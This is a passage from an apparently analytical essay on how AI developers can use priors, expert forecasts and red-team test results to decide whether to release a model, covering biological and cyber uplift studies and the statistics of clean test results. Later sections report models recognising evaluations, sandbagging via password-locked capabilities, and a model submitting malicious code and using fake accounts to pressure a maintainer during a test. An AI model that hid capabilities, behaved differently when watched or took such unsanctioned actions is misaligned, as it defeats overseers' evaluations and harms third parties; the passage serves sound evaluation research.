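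Committing to the rule in advance avoids the reversal. A regulator could require the developer to register the rule before testing and to follow it. This would also prevent a developer from seeing the results and then choosing whichever calculation favours release. But the developer may then have to take an action that its criterion no longer supports when reapplied after testing. A Bayesian can fairly regard this as a defect that a single prior would avoid.

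Many Bayesians would say that uncertainty about the prior is no reason to abandon averaging. If several priors are plausible, one can give each a weight and average them. In the running example, Bayes risk is a straight line in p, so only the average prior matters. With equal weights, the two experts' estimates of 2% and 12% average 7%, which is below the 8.3% threshold, so the tolerant rule is best. On this view, the spread between the estimates does not affect the choice of rule, though it may be a reason to gather more evidence.

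Averaging the experts' estimates is the right approach when the developer has some basis for the weights, such as a record of how accurate each expert's past forecasts were. It avoids the inconsistent plans and uses everything the developer knows. Without such a record, the weights are as arbitrary as the prior they replace. For example, giving the more worried expert a weight of 70% instead of 50% raises the average from 7% to 9% and makes the strict rule the better one.

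## How well the probability of hazard is known

A developer needs evidence to choose a prior, or even a range of priors. Researchers have published many estimates of how AI models might contribute to biological and cyber attacks. Most are estimates of the yearly probability of a catastrophe or of how much a model helps someone attempting a difficult task, and almost none are estimates of the probability that a particular model is hazardous.

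Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that connects these quantities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

In the running example, the first factor is the prior. The other two affect the loss from releasing a hazardous model. Suppose one analyst gives a model a 20% chance of having the capability and, if it does, a 0.05% chance per year that someone uses it to cause a disaster. Another analyst puts these chances at 2% and 0.5%. Both get a yearly risk of 0.01%. They should choose nearly the same rule, because the choice depends on the odds of hazard multiplied by L, and the second analyst's L is ten times as large. But a developer who took the prior from the second analyst and the loss from the first would release too readily.

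### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides a large set of expert estimates for biology. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong prediction records, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar figures.

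Safeguards greatly lowered the experts' estimates. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These figures describe the whole world, not one release, and they limit the prior only loosely. Take an expert who holds both median views. Write p for the probability that AI reaches the virologists' level, and b for the yearly risk if it does not. Then

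0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × b.

Since b cannot be negative, p is at most 20%. If b is 0.1%, p is about 14%, and if b is 0.2%, p is about 8%. So a difference of 0.1 percentage points in b, which no data could settle, can move p across the 8.3% boundary between the strict and tolerant rules. Also, p is the probability that some AI model has the capability, not that a particular one does.

Nobody can yet compare the forecasts for 2028 with the outcome, which will be only weak evidence about their accuracy. If the yearly risk is 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it, a year with no epidemic lowers the odds that the capability exists by only about 1%. The institute was able to check one part of the survey, in which most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

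### Trials with novices

A trial can measure directly how much AI models help people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

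The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is far from statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured the models. Among participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the rest. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

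The help from AI models looks much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken. However, only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests a more skilled user could have got more help.

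Developers' own trials have been smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic found that its models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons. This result contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of five, one person's success changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

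All these trials estimate the average help that particular models gave to a particular kind of user. METR (2026), an evaluation group, warns that the Active Site trial, which one of its researchers helped run, addressed only the threat from novices doing laboratory work. The trial may also underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. About 40% of the participants with AI models never uploaded an image to one, although this might have helped them find mistakes.

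### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial gave forecasters a rare chance to compare their judgement with an outcome. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

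| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated how much the models would help. In the institute's earlier survey, most participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test. A developer therefore cannot correct expert forecasts by raising or lowering all of them.

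Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among those who predicted the trial best, the middle half still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Some of this disagreement may be unrelated to AI, because the question included accidental laboratory leaks.

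Sixty-five people answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers, so this is weak evidence that the new forecasts are more accurate.

The superforecasters' better predictions give some support to lower estimates of biological risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. But predicting one trial is different from predicting a catastrophe, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single noisy result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether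 superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's capability would help with a specific step of a cyberattack.

### From help for novices to a probability of hazard

A developer has to decide how much help makes a model hazardous before it can use a trial to set a prior probability of hazard. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers one possible threshold. It considers AI systems that enable an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also help them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

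Suppose that a model is hazardous if it raises novices' success by at least 10 percentage points, and that the three core tasks of the Active Site trial are a fair substitute for making influenza. The second assumption is doubtful because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps. A rise of 10 points from a base of 6.6% makes success about 2.5 times as likely.

For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A lognormal distribution approximates this uncertainty and also reproduces their figure of 78% for the chance that the models helped at all. Under this distribution, the probability that the models of mid-2025 were hazardous is about 1.5%. If a hazardous model is instead defined as one that causes a rise of at least 5 points, the same evidence gives a probability of about 15%.

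Without the pooled analysis, the trial rules out much less. The 95% confidence interval for the main comparison extends to a ratio of 2.62, which would raise success from 6.6% to about 17%. A company could truthfully say that the trial found no significant effect, even though its results are compatible with an effect large enough to be hazardous under the stricter definition.

### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

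Estimates of cyber risk are easier to correct than estimates of biological risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that analysts can check cyber estimates against breach reports and counts of known vulnerabilities, whereas deliberate biological attacks have been very few and very different from one another. But past breaches cannot show how much a new AI model would help an attacker, so researchers have asked experts to infer this from the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

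Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to estimate the probability that a criminal group using an AI model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the probability without AI was 25%. To specify the model's ability, they picked five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The five puzzles had times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and the experts gave an estimate for each, imagining that it was the hardest the model could solve.

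Seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the task. The other five put the probability at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures cover only one step of an attack and assume the earlier steps have succeeded.

The experts worked in two groups. For the fourth puzzle, which had taken people about four hours, the three remaining experts in one group gave estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from such a model. The second thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware development, which involves many connected problems. Trials with people attempting realistic tasks might resolve this disagreement. More accurate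 benchmark scores would not, because both groups had the same information about what the model could do.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models whole attacks in nine scenarios. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. For one scenario, nine experts gave two rounds of estimates. They disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. Their estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder.

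Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate them. The simulated estimates of risk were lower than the human experts' and more certain, especially for highly capable AI. The human experts disagreed most about highly capable AI, so the extra certainty is no reason to trust the lower estimates. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

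*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends that analysts merge expert opinions into a single probability distribution. This suits a developer who minimises the Bayes risk, but one who uses Γ-minimax needs each expert's estimate to form a set of priors.

### Earlier models as a reference class

A prior can also come from the record of earlier models. If h of n earlier models were hazardous, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be. This is 14% if none of the last five models was hazardous, 4.5% if none of the last twenty was, and 9.1% if one of the last twenty was. The prior can therefore fall on either side of 8.3%, depending on which models the developer includes and whether it counts a case such as GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities as hazardous.

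The rule assumes that the new model is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. That assumption is hard to defend when models are improving quickly. According to METR, four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a more specific reason for doubt, based on the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 participants with AI models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

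This matters because choosing the pieces is a computational problem, and AI models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This is good evidence that the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models, but a new trial would be stronger evidence, since people with better advice could still fail at the next step. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never a reliable barrier, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

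The record of actual misuse is just as hard to interpret. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But a dangerous capability may exist for years before anyone tries to use it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research by scientists using Anthropic's models. Trials with novices are weak evidence of how much scientists would gain.

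### Harms nobody has listed

All these estimates start from a danger that someone has already described. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the main limitation of current risk analysis is that nobody can list the large-scale harms that advanced AI might cause. Regulators of a new drug usually know what liver damage or cancer looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, some of the relevant events may be ones that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for people's tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones.

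Even a long list of risks can omit hazards that no one has identified. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts in 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from AI might be over five years. The 24 categories they assessed came from 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks, so they covered only what earlier authors had thought of. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

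Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated process with separate roles:

1. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened, including their causes and what might prevent or limit them.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate each scenario's probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Decision makers combine the estimates, and the teams begin again with new or revised scenarios.

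The model for this is an exercise that the US government requires of insurers. For example, it asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a specified wind speed and direction. The detail gives underwriters something definite to price. In the simplest calculation, catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ per year and cause an average loss E[Z], so the expected loss per year is λ × E[Z]. Leaving out a kind of catastrophe makes this figure too low, however accurate the other estimates are.

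In their formal model, repeating the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on observed events alone, under reasonable assumptions about its cost. They also find value in keeping the writers and underwriters independent. That seems wise, because a vivid story can make an event feel more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. The process can reduce alarm as well as add to it, since the underwriters may conclude that a frightening scenario is very improbable.

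The proposal is a good way to lengthen the list, but it does not provide the missing data. Underwriters normally learn from claims, and a catastrophe that has never happened has produced none. They would also estimate yearly rates and losses, which would help a developer more with L than with the prior for a particular model.

A developer could instead reserve some probability for an unlisted hazard. If test campaigns cannot detect it, as with the concealed hazard discussed earlier, a reserve of more than about 1% at L = 100 rules out ever releasing the model, even under the Bayes criterion. Nobody has a principled way to choose between reserves of 0.5% and 2%.

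### Whether the ranges are narrow enough

At L = 100, the decision after one successful campaign out of three depends on whether the prior is above or below 8.3%. The trial evidence for the models of mid-2025 gives a prior of about 1.5%, clearly on the tolerant side, if a hazardous model is one that adds 10 percentage points to novices' success rate. If 5 points are enough, the prior is about 15%. But the smaller effect would presumably do less harm. If it did half as much, L would be 50 and the boundary would rise to about 15%, almost exactly equal to the prior. The prior should probably be higher for a newer and more capable model, but no published trial shows by how much.

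The loss ratio is at least as uncertain. The estimate of $100 billion a year would make L equal to 100 if one release caused all that harm and withholding an acceptable model cost $1 billion a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median figures imply an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly risk of an epidemic. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum the question covered, that increase would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the other estimate. L would then be about 10 and the boundary about 47%.

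The cyber estimates are wide, but they can still be enough to choose a rule. Suppose a model can solve the fourth Cybench puzzle, and that "hazardous" means giving criminals at least a 50% chance of creating the malware. One group of experts would call the model hazardous and the other would not. At L = 100, the developer should use the strict rule if the probability that the first group is right is between 8.3% and 87.9%, so the developer doesn't need to decide which group to believe. At L = 10, the range is about 47% to 99%, so giving the two groups equal weight puts the developer just inside it.

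## How far test results can replace the prior

Strong enough tests would make most disagreements about the prior irrelevant. In the running example, each campaign changes the odds of hazard by a factor of 9. Suppose an optimist puts the prior probability of hazard at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 99%. With three campaigns, the optimist should use the tolerant rule and the pessimist should never release, so their decisions will differ about 97% of the time if the model is acceptable. With eleven campaigns, the optimist should release the model after up to five successes and the pessimist after up to three. They disagree only after four or five successes, which happens with probability 1.8% if the model is acceptable and 0.03% if it is hazardous.

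This works because the results are much more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, and because both people know the elicitation rates. Real tests often lack one or both features.

### The evidence in a clean result

In many safety tests, testers send the model a fixed list of several hundred harmful requests and count the harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a result with no harmful answers should move the odds that the model is hazardous.

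Call the probability that a prompt draws a harmful answer the harm rate. Suppose that a hazardous model has a harm rate of h and an acceptable one has half that rate. Suppose also that every prompt has the same chance of drawing a harmful answer, and that, for a given harm rate, the answer to one prompt has no bearing on the others. A hazardous model then passes all n prompts with probability (1 − h)ⁿ and an acceptable one with probability (1 − h/2)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

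Λ = [(1 − h) / (1 − h/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench is a widely used list of 520 prompts. If h is 0.1%, a hazardous model passes the whole list 59.4% of the time and an acceptable one 77.1%. Passing therefore multiplies the odds of hazard by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. At L = 100, it raises the highest prior at which the developer can release the model from about 1% to only 1.3%, whereas three failed campaigns raise it to 87.9%.

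The same result looks more impressive as a confidence bound. By the rule of three, zero harmful answers in n independent trials give a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of roughly 3/n. For 520 prompts the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a harm rate of 0.57% or more would pass at most 5% of the time, but concluding that the harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% probability would require a prior. If the developer's limit is 0.1%, the bound is too loose to establish that the model meets it.

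The developer can calculate in advance how many clean prompts would justify release. The posterior odds must be at most 1/L, so with prior odds of O, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O). Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(L × O) / ln[(1 − h/2) / (1 − h)],

which is close to 2 ln(L × O)/h when h is small. At L = 100, the numbers are:

| Unacceptable harm rate | Acceptable harm rate | Clean prompts needed, prior of 50% | Clean prompts needed, prior of 2% |
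|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 | 142 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 | 1,426 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 | 14,266 |

In this table, the number of prompts needed depends on the prior, but it depends more on the harm rate. Lowering the prior from 50% to 2% reduces the number by a factor of about 6.5, while every tenfold fall in the harm rate multiplies it by ten. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for a harm rate of 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, it is enough only under the 2% prior, and for a rate of 0.01%, it is far too small under either prior.

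The number of clean prompts needed also depends on the gap between the two harm rates. If an acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 4,603 would be enough, instead of the 9,204 in the middle row. If its harm rate were 90% of the unacceptable model's, about 46,000 would be needed.

A single harmful answer can raise or lower the odds that a model is hazardous, depending on h, the rate at which a hazardous model gives harmful answers. If h is 0.1%, one harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds of hazard by 1.54. If h is 1%, it multiplies them by 0.15, because a hazardous model would give about five harmful answers on average. A policy of withholding any model that gives one harmful answer would therefore sometimes withhold a model after a result that made hazard less likely.

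This reasoning applies to how often a model does harm, not to whether it has a capability at all. One harmful output that testers can reproduce is very strong evidence that the model has the capability. A test in which no prompt produces a harmful output is almost no evidence that the capability is absent if ordinary prompts would hardly ever elicit it.

### Campaigns and lists of prompts

Kaur applies the same formula to campaigns by replacing the harm rates with elicitation rates, and illustrates it with 0.9 and 0.1, the values from the running example. If the unacceptable harm rate is 0.1%, a developer would need about 4,400 prompts, all with clean results, to match the evidence from one failed campaign.

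The difference comes from how often each kind of model passes. A hazardous model passes a campaign 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time, but they pass a single prompt 99.9% and 99.95% of the time, respectively.

Even skilled testers can produce weak evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of hazardous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the graders count any alarming answer as a success. Five failed campaigns of this kind divide the odds of hazard by about 7.6, which is less than one failed campaign does in the running example. If both rates were 90%, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. Readers therefore need a company to report both rates, not only how often its testers succeed against hazardous models.

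The developer also has to count campaigns correctly. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has completed one campaign. A second, independent campaign requires a different tester who starts over without the first tester's notes. Counting the hundred prompts as separate campaigns would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Measuring the elicitation rate

Kaur proposes using a positive control to estimate the elicitation rate for a hazardous model. Testers run the same kind of campaign on a reference model known to have the capability and record how often they succeed. Tests of the new model cannot provide this rate, because nobody knows whether that model is hazardous. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish the success rate.

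A small control experiment leaves a lot of uncertainty about the elicitation rate. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the reference model, the best estimate of the rate is 0.9, but the 95% lower confidence bound is only about 0.61. Three failed campaigns divide the odds of hazard by 729 if the rate is 0.9, but only by about 12 if it is 0.61. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 0.9 would take 29 successes in a row.

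Even if a developer averages over uncertainty in the elicitation rate, failed campaigns are weaker evidence of safety than they would be if the rate were known. Suppose the developer first treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees nine successes in ten attempts. The probability that three campaigns all fail against a hazardous model is then 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if the rate were known to be 0.9. Three failures divide the odds of hazard by about 66, and the highest prior at which they justify release falls from 87.9% to 40%. From the developer's point of view, the campaigns are not independent, because each failure makes it more likely that the elicitation method is poor.

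The developer also needs the elicitation rate for an acceptable model, which is harder to measure because doing so requires a model known to lack the capability. Kaur recommends using an upper bound when there is no good estimate, so that the developer does not overstate the evidence from a failed campaign.

The reference model will usually be older than the new one, and a method that works on it may miss what a more capable model can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an evaluator who estimates how dangerous an AI system is from the most severe danger found in testing. This estimate is a lower bound, so it is too low on average, and the error grows if the tests don't improve along with the models.

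### Correlated prompts and unfamiliar conditions

The sample sizes in the table assume independent prompts, but test lists often contain many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians often approximate the loss of information by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the requirement of 9,204 prompts rises to about 31,000.

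Readers can rarely make this correction from published results. For example, Anthropic reported in 2023 that 4 of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to give an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the company sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so the proportion of answers that would harm a user is unknown. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one result with exact figures for both harmful cases and trials, and none with information about the correlation.

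Even when test prompts are independent, a clean result on them places no limit on the harm rate for a different set of requests unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and another list, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real users, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is limited evidence of a problem, because most of the real requests were ordinary. The lists may resemble actual attacks much more closely, but there is no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

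The number of requests after release creates a further difficulty. A harm rate of 0.01% would probably escape a test with 520 prompts, but over a million similar requests it would lead to about 100 harmful answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They used the fact that a prompt which produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one if a user repeated it often enough. Their method has three steps:

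1. Estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in the test.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line to how they rise with the number of prompts, after a suitable transformation.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated releases of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

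This method extracts much more information from a clean result than counting zeros does. But a tenfold error is large when it changes the required number of prompts tenfold, as in the table above. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and later requests come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the first step more efficient by estimating the probability of a harmful answer with about a tenth of the usual number of samples, but this does not make the prompts any more representative.

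For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the same clean record can support very different conclusions. In a 2024 evaluation, Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones and started two Gemini models ten times from a prepared state before each one. Both models failed all forty runs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts one could allow while keeping the chance of completing the whole task below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

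The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row would be about one in 17,000, but four successes over a few dozen attempts would be quite likely. The calculation also assumes that an agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests do not check this assumption, and that it fails if the attempts share a hidden cause of success.

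### Models that recognise tests or hide capabilities

A model's tendency to behave differently in tests is an especially troublesome hidden cause, because it can affect every campaign at once. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

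Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when someone asks them. Whether they act on it is less clear:

- *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.
- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases this made the model more likely to take harmful actions.
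- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that points the other way. When reasoning models stated that they were being tested, this had little effect on their behaviour.

Models often recognise that they are being tested, and this sometimes changes their behaviour, but nobody yet has a general figure for how often it does. At least one outside evaluator has refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

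When a model recognises that it is being tested, good results lose much more of their value as evidence than bad ones do. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In later simulations, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous.

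Newer models behaved better in the test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Good behaviour in the test fits both explanations.

In capability tests, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without retraining the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging the other three. With 80 more person-hours and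 permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct example of the task did restore the underperforming models' full ability. The same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. The result may be too optimistic, however. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked capabilities may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for its own reasons.

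A check that takes less work comes from clinical psychology. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers should score near chance, so a score well below chance suggests they know the right answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that this check fails for small language models. When told to underperform, the models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers.

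Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and could not reliably tell the simulation from real use.

The possibility of hiding puts a limit on what any number of campaigns can achieve. Suppose that a hazardous model has a probability s of hiding its capability from every campaign, and that while hiding it gives the same results as an acceptable model. If Λ is the likelihood ratio of the results without hiding, the ratio with it is

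s + (1 − s) × Λ.

This can never fall below s. If s is 20%, even a thousand failed campaigns could not divide the odds of hazard by more than 5, and at L = 100 the developer could release the model only if the prior was below about 4.8%. A developer who wants to decide on the basis of the tests therefore needs a second prior, for whether the model is hiding something. The sandbagging experiment cannot supply it. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from only ten models, including a practice round, and one team of evaluators.

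### The running example with weaker tests

Suppose the testers have less skill or time than the developer assumed, so the elicitation rate for a hazardous model is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The rate for an acceptable model stays at 0.1, so the frequentist risks under "acceptable" don't change. As noted earlier, the strict rule then lets a hazardous model through 12.5% of the time, which raises the rule's frequentist risk under "hazardous" from 0.1 to 12.5.

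| Decision rule | Frequentist risk if acceptable | If hazardous, rate of 0.9 | If hazardous, rate of 0.5 | Bayes risk at a 2% prior, rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.000 |
| Release if at most two succeed | 0.001 | 27.1 | 87.5 | 1.751 |
| Tolerant rule | 0.028 | 2.8 | 50 | 1.027 |
| Strict rule | 0.271 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.516 |
| Never release | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.980 |

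At a prior of 2%, the Bayes choice moves from the tolerant rule to the strict one. A developer who still believes the rate is 0.9 would keep using the tolerant rule and would have a higher expected loss than if it never released anything. The minimax choice among the five rules moves from the strict rule to never releasing.

The strict rule is now best for priors between about 0.6% and 5.5%, down from 8.3–87.9%, and above 5.5% the developer should never release the model. One success and two failures were evidence against hazard when the rate was 0.9, but they now multiply the odds of hazard by about 1.5.

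More campaigns can make up for the lower rate if their failures are independent. With seven campaigns, releasing only after a clean record has a worst-case risk of 0.78, so the minimax criterion again permits release.

An average success rate of 0.5 can also arise if a hazardous model has a 50% chance of hiding from every campaign. Each campaign then succeeds with a probability of 0.9 if the model is not hiding and 0.1 if it is. Under the strict rule, the developer would release a hazardous model 36.5% of the time instead of 12.5%. The results can at most halve the odds of hazard, so a developer with a prior of 2% would still have a posterior just above 1% and should withhold the model, however many campaigns fail.

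## Delay, limited release and rival developers

A developer usually has more than two options. It can give a model to a few chosen users, hold it back for some months, or release it in a form that it can later withdraw. Leave the tests out for now, and add a limited release to the running example:

| Action | Loss if acceptable | Loss if hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Limited release | 0.3 | 0.8 |
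| Withhold | 1 | 0 |

Limited release has a loss of 0.3 if the model is acceptable, because most people who would benefit from it cannot use it, and a loss of 0.8 if the model is hazardous, because one of the chosen users might misuse it or let it leak.

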